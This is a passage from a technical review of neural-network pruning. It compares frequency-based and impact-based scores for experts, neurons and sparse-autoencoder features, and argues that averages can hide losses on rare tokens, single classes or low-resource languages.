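Li and Xu compared their score, FN-Prune, with Frequency by removing the same number of experts from every layer. With half of OLMoE's experts removed, perplexity on encyclopedia text was 32.5 for FN-Prune and 49.1 for Frequency, compared with 15.4 for the unpruned model. FN-Prune's gains over Frequency were smaller on Qwen3-30B and ERNIE-4.5-21B. With a quarter of the experts removed, FN-Prune did better than Frequency only on ERNIE, where perplexity was 8.27 instead of 8.50.

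FN-Prune also achieved lower perplexity than ten published methods when half the experts were removed, but its comparison with REAP is hard to trust. In the FN-Prune study, removing a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts with REAP lowered the model's MMLU score to 40.3, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 75.1 for the same model and pruning level.

Li and Xu tested the score with and without frequency on OLMoE and ERNIE, and including frequency gave the best average perplexity. They calibrated and measured perplexity on text from the same collection, the situation in which Liu and colleagues recommend including frequency. On ERNIE alone, a simpler score did better, which averages the squared size of an expert's contribution over only the tokens that use that expert.

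### Groups that span several layers

Most of these methods remove the same share of experts from each layer, although experts in different layers also interact. Tseng and colleagues extended HOPE to pairs of experts in different layers and let the program set how many experts to remove from each layer. It removed many from the earliest layers. With half of all experts removed, Qwen3.5-35B solved 23.0% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks under the extended method and 42.3% under ordinary HOPE, although its Tulu 3 average was higher under the extended method (48.1 against 42.9).

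Li and Xu saw a similar failure when they ranked OLMoE's experts across the whole model instead of within each layer. Perplexity rose above 2,300 when they removed 50% of the experts. Comparing scores between layers can therefore do far more harm than using a slightly worse score within each layer.

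## Neurons that matter for rare words and single classes

A pruned network can score well on average and still fail on a small group of inputs. Researchers saw this when they deleted single units (neurons or channels) from image classifiers.

### One unit and one class

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured how well a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene could tell ski resorts from all other scenes. The intact network scored 81.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer responds to snow. According to Bau Lab's tutorial, removing that unit lowers accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 points, or about 30% of the network's advantage over guessing.

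They also removed larger sets of units, ranked by how much each one mattered for ski resorts.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0 | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Removing 20 units left the network almost unable to recognize ski resorts but lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on other images, so the result isn't a chance effect of choosing the worst units. The other classes showed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class.

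Bau and colleagues counted a unit as responding wherever its activation was in its own top 1%. Every unit therefore had the same usage frequency by definition, so usage frequency could not have identified the snow unit.

Two years earlier, researchers at DeepMind had reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, they scored each unit by its class selectivity:

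selectivity = (m − r) ÷ (m + r),

where m is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and r is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1. They then deleted units one at a time and measured the rise in loss over the whole test set. On MNIST, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage (0.095). On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so deleting selective units tended to do less harm. In a summary for general readers, Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, concluded that easily interpreted "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with no obvious pattern.

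Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that the two findings are compatible. They repeated the deletions on AlexNet, an older image classifier, and recorded the change in accuracy for each class. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Deleting any single unit in the layers they examined lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

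With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 36.5 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. Zhou and colleagues therefore also scored each unit by the largest accuracy drop that removing it caused in any class. Removing selective units caused smaller drops in overall accuracy, as the DeepMind researchers had found, but larger drops in the most affected class.

The largest of 365 accuracy drops is partly due to chance, since each class had only 200 test images. If a deletion changed the result on a random 5% of each class's images, equally often from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the worst class would appear to lose about 5 points. That is too little to explain losses of 15 to 50 points.

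*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that deleting a selective unit can lower accuracy on one class but raise it on others enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged. It also reports that the class that loses accuracy is not always the one that activates the unit most.

### Comparing a neuron's activity on two datasets

A cheaper way to look for specialists than ablation is to compare how active a neuron is on two kinds of data. Pochinkov and Schoots used this in 2024 to remove a skill from a model on purpose. They scored each neuron by a ratio:

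score = activity on the data to forget ÷ (activity on the data to retain + a small constant).

They tried four measures of activity: usage frequency, average absolute activation, root mean square and standard deviation. Suppose one neuron is active on 8% of tokens in code and 0.5% in other text, and a second is active on 40% of tokens in each. With usage frequency, the score is the ratio of the two percentages, which is about 16 for the first neuron and about 1 for the second. The first is therefore removed, although the second is active far more often on code.

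Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time, recalculating the scores after each step. In OPT-6.7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, they could cut accuracy on code by about 35% while accuracy on general text fell by 5%. When they cut accuracy on code by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. Recognizing birds was easy to separate from recognizing other things, while Python was harder to separate from other programming languages. The choice of activity measure hardly mattered for the feed-forward neurons of OPT, which uses ReLU, but it mattered considerably in Galactica, which uses a smooth activation function.

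The same ratio could help protect a skill by marking the neurons to keep. But it compares only activity, so a neuron with a high ratio may still have little impact on the output.

### Neurons with a large effect on rare words

A few common words make up much of any text, so they dominate the average loss. In two 2025 studies, *Emergent Specialization* and *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li looked for neurons that matter for rarer words. Both studies examine only the neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of language models.

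The studies define rare tokens differently. *Emergent Specialization* takes tokens below the 50th percentile of frequency in the training data and keeps only correctly spelled English words. *Distributed Specialization* first drops the very rarest tokens, which behaved erratically, then counts those below the 15th percentile as rare and everything above it as common.

Both studies draw on a sample of 25,088 tokens from C4. Liu, Wang and Li applied mean ablation to one neuron at a time and calculated

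influence = average over tokens of |loss after ablation − original loss|.

Because the score uses an absolute value, a high score doesn't mean that the neuron helps. Liu, Wang and Li found both neurons that promote rare tokens and neurons that suppress them.

They then ranked the neurons by influence. In Pythia-410M, the top 1.7%, or about 70 of 4,096 neurons, formed what they call a plateau. Influence across the next 11% or so followed a power law, falling in proportion to a fixed power of the rank. It fell faster still across the remaining 87.4%, which had a negligible effect. In the second study, the plateau contained about 1% of neurons and was absent when the tokens to be predicted were common.

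The companion paper *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) found that a neuron's influence on common tokens falls as its rank to the power of −1.84. If every neuron followed that curve exactly, the first would have 69 times the influence of the tenth, and the top ten would account for about 90% of the total. A few neurons therefore dominate for common tokens too. For rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons lay above the curve by more than 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of at least 1.6 if the logarithms are natural. The plateau is a moderate excess at the top of an already steep ranking. The number of neurons in it is also uncertain, since 15 to 20 is far fewer than 70.

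The plateau neurons tend to be active together. *Distributed Specialization* measured this by dividing the number of independent directions needed to explain 95% of the variation in a group's activations by the number of neurons in the group. The ratio was lower for plateau neurons (0.72 to 0.81) than for random ones (0.82 to 0.90). The paper found no sign of anything like a router. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens had a correlation of 0.89, and removing an influential attention head changed the plateau neurons' activity no more than removing a random head.

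The conclusion that these neurons don't form clusters has weaker support. A cluster here is a set of neurons whose activations are more closely related to each other than to those of other neurons. In *Distributed Specialization*, the clustering score was higher for plateau neurons than for random ones in all five models (for example, 0.38 against 0.15), but the difference was statistically significant in only one. Liu's companion paper found almost no difference in the two models it covers. If clusters exist, a method that deletes whole groups of related neurons could remove many of the influential ones at once.

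### Active rarely, or important for rare words

A neuron that matters for rare words can be active often. Suppose a neuron is active on every token, and removing it raises the score of every common word by 0.5. Suppose also that the model normally gives common words 99% of the total probability.

| Correct next word | Share of text | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1% | +0.496 |
| Common | 99% | −0.004 |
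| Average | 100% | +0.001 |

This neuron has a usage frequency of 100% and a total contribution of only 0.001, so pruning by frequency would keep it, but pruning by average loss would probably delete it. Deleting it would cut the probability of the correct word by 39% whenever that word is rare. By contrast, a specialist component in the usual sense, active on perhaps one token in a thousand, could respond to a pattern made up entirely of common words.

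Liu, Wang and Li measured influence on the loss for rare tokens but did not report how often the plateau neurons are active. Liu describes these neurons as largely inactive when the token is common, but the experiments don't establish this. The absence of a plateau for common tokens doesn't establish it either, because it describes the shape of the whole ranking rather than the influence of particular neurons. These results are therefore not evidence that low usage frequency identifies the neurons needed for rare words.

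Different component rankings for rare and common words don't prove that a model uses different mechanisms for them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in a random sequence, using words from four frequency bands. For each band, they searched for a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that was enough to do the task. The sets looked different, and those for rare words were larger, but a set found on one band generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands kept at least 99% of the performance. The test treats each feed-forward block as one unit, so it can't rule out specialized neurons inside a block.

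### Groups of neurons that work together

Neurons, like experts, can be redundant, so scoring them one at a time can miss an important group. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B using ten million prompts. For each prompt, they took the five neurons in each layer with the highest estimated impact on the predicted next token (activation times gradient). They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their separate frequencies, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting graph into communities.

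They then tested each community on new prompts and measured the change in the model's prediction by KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.2 means the token's probability fell to 82%, and 0.7 means it fell to 50%. A few "always-on" neurons, which rank among the most important on over 20% of prompts, stay in place during the second and third tests.

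| Test | Neurons set to zero in the tested layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All but the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All but the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

The second test makes the third meaningful. In layers that hardly affect a prediction, any community would appear sufficient.

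One community has six neurons, in six different layers, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". On prompts ending in "an", removing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave 0.053. But removing any one of the six had almost no effect, even with the other neurons in those layers already set to zero. The average divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07, compared with 0.06 for the full community. A ranking based on removing one neuron at a time would therefore mark all six as safe to remove.

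Even the damage from removing all six neurons could barely show in the average loss. The full community passed the three tests on 20,339 prompts, about 0.2% of those tested. A divergence of 5 on those prompts, with no effect elsewhere, would average about 0.01 across all prompts. Some communities have no backups, however. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

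Communities of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts. In a smaller comparison, randomly shuffled communities did so on about 3%. For the remaining roughly 90% of prompts, either no small group explains a layer's contribution or the method failed to find one. Shilov and colleagues note that the method finds frequent behaviors more easily, so it may miss groups that matter for rare inputs.

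The smaller comparison also tested whether activity alone could find these groups. Communities built from activation size explained 2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than shuffled communities did. Those built from the gradient alone explained 6.3%, and those built from activation times gradient explained 9.9%. A neuron's activity was useful only when combined with an estimate of its effect on the output.

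### What to report beside the average

Average accuracy across languages can hide a large loss in one of them. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with WANDA, a method that scores each weight by its size times the norm of its input on calibration data. The model's accuracy on questions in English fell by 1.1 points, while its accuracy on questions in Swahili fell by 21.3 points. On a subset covering nine languages, average accuracy fell by 9.1 points, from 46.9% to 37.8%, which is far more than the drop in English and less than half the drop in Swahili.

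As with pruned experts, multiple-choice questions hid much of the damage. When the model could choose from four answers, average accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%. Wen and colleagues found that, among questions the intact model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model could answer 39% of the Swahili ones only as multiple choice, compared with 12% of the English ones. Adding one worked example to the prompt repaired some of this loss, reducing the gap between the intact and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 points.

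A pruning report should therefore show performance gains and losses separately for every class, language or subject that users care about. For language models, the tests should include written answers. Comparing answers to the same questions before and after pruning shows which abilities disappeared, even where new correct answers offset the losses.

The rise in loss should also be reported separately for each frequency band of the correct next token. The bands have to be fixed in advance and stated, because "rare" can mean half of the vocabulary or a small part of it. Training can already put rare words at a disadvantage. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that weight decay, a common way of keeping weights small during training, harms rare tokens without visibly affecting the average loss.

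Some developers accept worse performance on rare words. *COMPACT* (2025) prunes a model partly by deleting rare tokens from its vocabulary. The model can still read the affected words because the tokenizer splits them into shorter, more common tokens. The paper reports the share of words affected in each test dataset. Measuring loss on those words alone would show how much the change hurts performance.

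The report should also name the worst group and its size, because a very small group can't support a firm conclusion. If pruning changes whether five answers are correct, chance alone would make all five changes for the worse about 3% of the time. A true loss of 10 points produces five right answers turned wrong in a group of about 50 questions, so it is easy to miss in smaller groups. But if a researcher searches many groups for the worst one, some group will look bad by luck. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the worst group on one half of the test data and measuring its loss on the other half.

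## Rare and frequent features in pruned language models

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so its usage frequency can combine several uses. Researchers therefore also divide a model's activations into features, each meant to represent one thing. A study from March 2026 examined which features remain in three small language models after pruning removes many of their weights. Rare features survived much better than frequent ones, which seems to contradict the concern that pruning harms specialists. But the result may come from how the researchers matched features, and it doesn't show that the surviving features affect the output.

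### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the hidden states of a finished language model. Its encoder turns a hidden state h into a long list of activations z, one per feature and most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

z = σ(W_enc × h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec × z + b_dec

Here σ is an activation function such as ReLU, and b_enc and b_dec are biases. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ while keeping z sparse, either by penalizing the sum of the activations or by keeping only the k largest (a TopK autoencoder).

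Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state (3, 4) can be written as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Training favors using the third because that takes one active feature instead of two.

A feature's usage frequency is usually called its firing rate. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders that keep 64 of 16,384 features on each token, so the average firing rate is about 0.4%.

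Some features stop firing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, call a feature dead if it fires on fewer than one token in a million. Gerasimov and colleagues try to revive dead features during training by making them reconstruct what the active features miss. Deleting a dead feature doesn't change the autoencoder's output, but it also removes nothing from the language model. Unlike an expert, which is a block of weights, a feature is a direction in the activations that many weights produce together.

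### Magnitude pruning and Wanda

The March 2026 study pruned individual weights in two ways: by magnitude and with Wanda, the method that Wen and colleagues tested on Qwen3-8B. Wanda's score comes from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023):

Wanda score = |w| × ‖x‖,

where w is the weight and ‖x‖ is the norm of its input over the calibration tokens. As *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains, Wanda ranks the incoming weights of each neuron separately and deletes those with the lowest scores.

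The norm combines how often an input is active with how strong it is:

‖x‖ = √(number of tokens × usage frequency × average squared input when active).

For example, an input that equals 1 on 500 of 1,000 tokens and 0 on the rest has a norm of √500, or about 22.4, the same as an input that equals 10 on 5 tokens and 0 on the rest. Deleting a weight changes the neuron's sum by w × x on each token, so the squared Wanda score is the total squared change across tokens. This is a form of total contribution, measured at the neuron rather than at the model's output.

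Wanda still treats each input separately. If two inputs are always equal and have weights of 1 and −1, deleting both weights changes nothing, but Wanda counts both as contributing. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) compares Wanda with SparseGPT, which accounts for such relationships between inputs.

### Survival by firing rate

The March 2026 study covered Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers removed 20–60% of the weights from Gemma 3 1B and 30–50% from the other two, without retraining the models. They trained several autoencoders on each intact and pruned model, using different random seeds (the numbers that determine an autoencoder's starting weights).

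They sorted the intact model's features into five groups by firing rate, from the rarest fifth to the most frequent. They counted a feature as surviving if an autoencoder trained on the pruned model had a feature with a very similar decoder direction, measured by cosine similarity. The table shows the survival rates for Llama 3.2 1B.

| Pruning method | Weights removed | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
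|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Wanda | 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Magnitude | 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |

The study reports 17 combinations of model, method and share of weights removed. In 11 of them, feature survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent, giving a rank correlation of −1. Four others had correlations of −0.8 or stronger, and two had weaker ones. The two runs on a deep layer of Gemma 3 failed because of numerical overflow, so the pattern there is unknown.

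Wanda preserved up to 3.7 times as many features as magnitude pruning. In Llama with half the weights removed, switching from magnitude pruning to Wanda raised the survival rate of the most frequent fifth of features from 1.5% to 22.9%. The rate for the rarest fifth rose less, from 77.2% to 91.3%. This is consistent with Wanda's score, which is higher for weights whose inputs are often active.

### Did the rare features really survive?

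The study suggests that rare features belong to specialized circuits that pruning preserves, while frequent features reflect generic processing that the remaining weights can rebuild in another form. Frequent features may also share more weights with other features, which would make pruning more likely to disturb them. Testing this would require measuring how many weights each feature depends on, since survival rates alone don't measure this. The pruning rules don't specifically protect specialized circuits. Magnitude pruning ignores inputs, and Wanda gives low scores to weights on rarely active inputs unless those inputs are strong when active.

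The matching method offers a simpler explanation. An autoencoder starts with random decoder directions. When a feature is off for a token, it contributes nothing to ĥ, so the reconstruction error on that token doesn't change its direction. A rare feature may therefore stay close to its starting direction. If the autoencoders for the intact and pruned models start from the same seed, such features will match even if they represent nothing in either model. Frequent features are updated much more often, so their directions depend more on the model's activations, which pruning has changed.

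Korznikov and colleagues provide evidence that an autoencoder's directions can move very little during training. In one of their autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, most directions were still close to their random starting values after 5% of training. By then the autoencoder explained 80% of the variance in the hidden states, compared with 86% at the end. They also trained autoencoders whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. These explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% without the restriction, and their features were almost as easy to describe in words.

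In a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. A rare feature in an autoencoder may therefore not correspond to any rare feature in the model.

The March 2026 study's comparison of seeds strengthens this doubt. Only 2–4% of features were mutual nearest neighbors between autoencoders trained from different seeds. This rule is probably stricter than the one for survival, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, it would be surprising if changing the seed replaced nearly all the features while removing 30% of the model's weights left 96% of the rare ones intact. Shared starting directions would explain both results.

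The autoencoders also fitted the models poorly. They left 24–49% of the variance unexplained, whereas publicly available autoencoders left less than 2.5% unexplained on the Gemma models, even after Wanda removed half the weights.

Rare features are less reproducible than frequent ones across autoencoders trained with different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each on a billion tokens, and counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average chance of reappearing was about 75%. Features that reappeared in at most 5% of the other autoencoders fired at an average rate of 0.18%, compared with 0.44% for those that reappeared in at least 95%. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found less overlap in a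 larger autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, with only 30% of features shared across seeds.

A feature's lack of a match in the new autoencoder doesn't prove that pruning destroyed it. Two autoencoders can describe the same region of activations using different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. Features in that plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, while the others reappeared almost every time. Some frequent features in the pruning study may have appeared to die only because the new autoencoder divided the same information differently.

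The test would be more convincing if the researchers matched autoencoders with different seeds and reported how far each feature had moved from its starting direction. They could also strengthen it by using one fixed autoencoder on both models and checking whether each feature still fires on the same tokens.

### What survival says about impact

The March 2026 study also ablated single features and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. Features that survived pruning had almost the same impact as those that didn't, with a difference of at most 1.2%. The study concludes that survival doesn't predict importance.

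The size of the divergences suggests that the test couldn't have detected a difference. The average for the intact Gemma 3 was about 0.7, the level that Shilov and colleagues required before calling a whole community of neurons necessary. Removing one of 9,216 features, when that feature is inactive on most tokens, is unlikely to have such a large effect on average. If the researchers replaced the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, that replacement could account for most of the change, whichever feature they removed. The next table, which compares each intact model with the version that had 30% of its weights pruned by Wanda, is consistent with this explanation.

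| Model | Unexplained variance, intact | Unexplained variance, pruned | KL divergence, intact | KL divergence, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.367 | 0.350 | 0.695 | 0.268 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.409 | 0.402 | 0.907 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.356 | 0.373 | 0.497 | 0.565 |

In all three models, the divergence moved in the same direction as the reconstruction error. Subtracting only the ablated feature's contribution from the original hidden state would avoid the problem.

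Gupte and colleagues tested whether features keep their effects after pruning. They used the same pretrained autoencoders before and after, so they did not need to match features. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) had reported that autoencoders trained on an intact model work on its compressed version with a slight loss of performance.

In one test, Gupte and colleagues remove features linked to an irrelevant attribute, such as gender, and check whether a classifier stops using it to predict someone's profession. In another, they remove the features for one class and check whether only predictions for that class get worse. The table gives average scores for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B with half the weights removed; higher is better.

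| Test | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction preserves the model's predictions | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Removing features removes an irrelevant attribute | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| Removing features affects only the intended class | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

Magnitude pruning barely changed the first score but lowered the second by 57% and the third by 79%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a pruned model's activations well even when its individual features no longer have the effects they had before pruning.

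The survival rates therefore provide no evidence about whether rare features matter. They also can't show that deleting rare features is safe, because the researchers deleted weights, not features. The March 2026 study advises developers to check the firing rates of features they want to keep, such as those relevant to safety, because rare ones are more likely to survive. A safer check is to ablate those features in both the pruned and intact models and compare the effects.

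### Ablation and firing rate

The most direct test would ablate each of the five firing-rate groups separately and measure the damage, both on the tokens where those features fire and over all tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar test, but grouped features by whether they reappear across seeds. They removed random sets of reproducible features and sets of non-reproducible ones that were four times as large, because non-reproducible features activate less often and less strongly. Going by the average firing rates, the larger sets fired about 1.6 times as often in total, but removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to next-token predictions.

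Low firing rate alone therefore can't explain why the non-reproducible features had so little impact. Many of them respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Rare features can still be important, since even the reproducible ones fired on less than half a percent of tokens on average. Most of the correlations in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* also favored rare features.

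Some features fire on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found that these dense features often come in pairs with opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. When Sun and colleagues removed the dense features' directions from the language model's activations and trained a new autoencoder, it learned almost no dense features. The dense features therefore reflect something in the language model and aren't just a side effect of training the autoencoder.

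Some dense features have a clear role, such as tracking the position in a sentence or promoting words that start with a particular letter. Others are hard to interpret from the tokens they fire on. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, about 40% of dense features lie partly along directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Ablating some of these changed the entropy (uncertainty) of the predictions far more than ablating random features did, while ablating others had a negligible effect. Neither a high firing rate nor the lack of a clear meaning was enough to predict a feature's impact.

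*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 autoencoders and ranked features by their average share of the total activation, which combines firing rate with strength. A language model was given a written description of each feature and asked to order three texts by how strongly the feature responds to them. It ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% by chance. The small gap remained when they compared features with similar firing rates.

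The top quarter also had more near-duplicates, meaning features with similar decoder directions. In one autoencoder, a feature for "the" fired 316 times in a sample, and another for words such as "my" and "whose" fired 57 times. The two rarely fired together, but adding either direction to the hidden state had a similar effect on the model's predictions. An autoencoder can split one frequently used direction into several rarer features, so a feature can fire rarely even when the model uses its direction often.

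## Counting only the uses that change the output

Usage frequency can include many uses that make no difference. When Kleinegger and Alistarh blocked experts that the router would otherwise have selected, scores barely fell. An alternative is to count a component as used on an input only if removing it would change the output. Parameter decomposition takes this approach, splitting a network's weights into small pieces while learning which pieces each input needs.

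### Splitting a weight matrix

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe a method called SPD, which later work extended to language models. SPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ sum of U_c × V_cᵀ over all subcomponents c

Here U_c and V_c are lists of numbers. A subcomponent multiplies each of the matrix's inputs by the corresponding number in V_c and adds up the results to get a number h. It then adds h × U_c to the matrix's output.

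Suppose a matrix has three inputs and two outputs, and its output is

x₁ × (1, 0) + x₂ × (0, 1) + x₃ × (0.6, 0.8).

Each of the three terms can be a subcomponent, since SPD allows more subcomponents than the matrix has outputs. For the input (2, 0, 0), the output is (2, 0), which comes entirely from the first subcomponent.

The same matrix can be split in many other ways. SPD searches for a split where the network requires as few subcomponents as possible on each input.

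### Predicting and testing importance

The causal importance g of a subcomponent on an input is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 0, scaling the subcomponent down by any amount should leave the network's output unchanged. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay at full strength, and if g is 0.95, it can lose up to 5% of its strength.

Measuring g directly for every subcomponent and input would take far too much computation, so SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict g from h. To test the predictions, it draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by

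m = g + (1 − g) × r.

In the example, the correct values of g for the input (2, 0, 0) are 1, 0 and 0. The first subcomponent then keeps its full strength, and the output stays at (2, 0) whatever happens to the others. If the predictor wrongly predicted a g of 0.5 for the first subcomponent and r was 0.2, m would be 0.6 and the output would shrink to (1.2, 0).

Random scaling is a stricter test than switching off all the unimportant subcomponents together. Suppose two subcomponents contribute 3 and −3 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, but scaling them by 0.9 and 0.2 changes their total from 0 to 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1, so both count as important under random scaling.

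Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictors together to lower a total of four losses:

total = faithfulness + β₁ × reconstruction + β₂ × layerwise reconstruction + β₃ × importance

- Faithfulness is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.
- Reconstruction is the difference between the network's original output and its output with randomly scaled subcomponents.
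- Layerwise reconstruction is the same difference when only one matrix at a time has scaled subcomponents, which makes training less noisy.
- Importance is the sum of g^p over all subcomponents, where p is a positive number.

The last loss penalizes the predictors for setting every g to 1, which would otherwise always avoid errors, and the reconstruction losses penalize them for setting every g to 0.

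### Frequency of consequential use

Averaging g over N inputs gives a frequency that leaves out uses without consequences:

frequency of consequential use = (sum of g over the N inputs) ÷ N.

Suppose a subcomponent has a g of 1 on 5 of 1,000 inputs, 0.5 on another 10 and 0 on the rest. Its frequency of consequential use is 1%. Counting activations would give 100% if its h were nonzero on all 1,000 inputs.

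This number still doesn't measure how large the consequences are. In the first section's example, removing component A raised the loss by 0.01 on half of all inputs, and removing component B raised it by 1.0 on 0.5% of them. If β₃ is small enough for a rise of 0.01 to count, the frequency of consequential use is 50% for A and 0.5% for B. If β₃ is larger, A's frequency could drop to 0% while B's stays at 0.5%. The choice of β₃ therefore sets a hidden cutoff for impact, much like the cutoffs researchers choose for activations.

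A subcomponent that is never important has a frequency of zero. In the toy networks below, training shrank such subcomponents to almost nothing.

### Tests with known answers

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they mostly knew.

| Network | What SPD found |
|---|---|
| Five inputs squeezed into two dimensions | Five subcomponents, one per input; the other 15 available were negligible |
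| The same network with a 2 × 2 identity matrix in the middle | The same five, plus two that together form the identity matrix |
| 100 simple functions computed by 50 neurons | 100 subcomponents in the input matrix, one per function, and 50 in the output matrix that are always used together |
| The same kind of task spread over two or three layers | Input subcomponents for each function in every layer |

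In the first two networks, the subcomponents matched the correct directions to three decimal places. The output matrix in the third row is a weaker test because the researchers did not know what answer to expect. An earlier method had split that matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. Results for the deeper networks also varied with the random starting values.

### A small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole language model with an improved method called VPD. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed about 28 million of these, leaving out the matrices that convert between tokens and hidden states. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were "alive" at the end of training, meaning that their average g was above one in a million. On a typical token, 205 subcomponents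 had a g above zero, so an alive subcomponent was used on about 2% of tokens on average.

Some subcomponents are used almost constantly. One attention subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens, and removing it greatly reduced attention to the most recent tokens. Others have narrow roles, such as one that responds to the first character of an emoticon. When the researchers changed its output, the model began completing emoticons as surprised faces.

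Each subcomponent is spread across a whole matrix, so deleting the dead ones saves memory only if the rest take up less space stored separately than the full matrix does. The second layer's attention matrices have 386 live subcomponents, which would take about 593,000 numbers to store, instead of 2.36 million for the full matrices.

The next table gives the model's loss on new text when different subcomponents are switched on. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

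| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with a g above 0 raises the loss by 0.23, which typically cuts the probability of the correct token by about a fifth. The subcomponents that VPD calls unimportant therefore have some effect. But 205 subcomponents per token account for most of the model's performance, and raising the cutoff for g from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss. These tests switch subcomponents off separately for each token, so they don't measure how well a permanently compressed model would perform.

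### When the predicted importance is wrong

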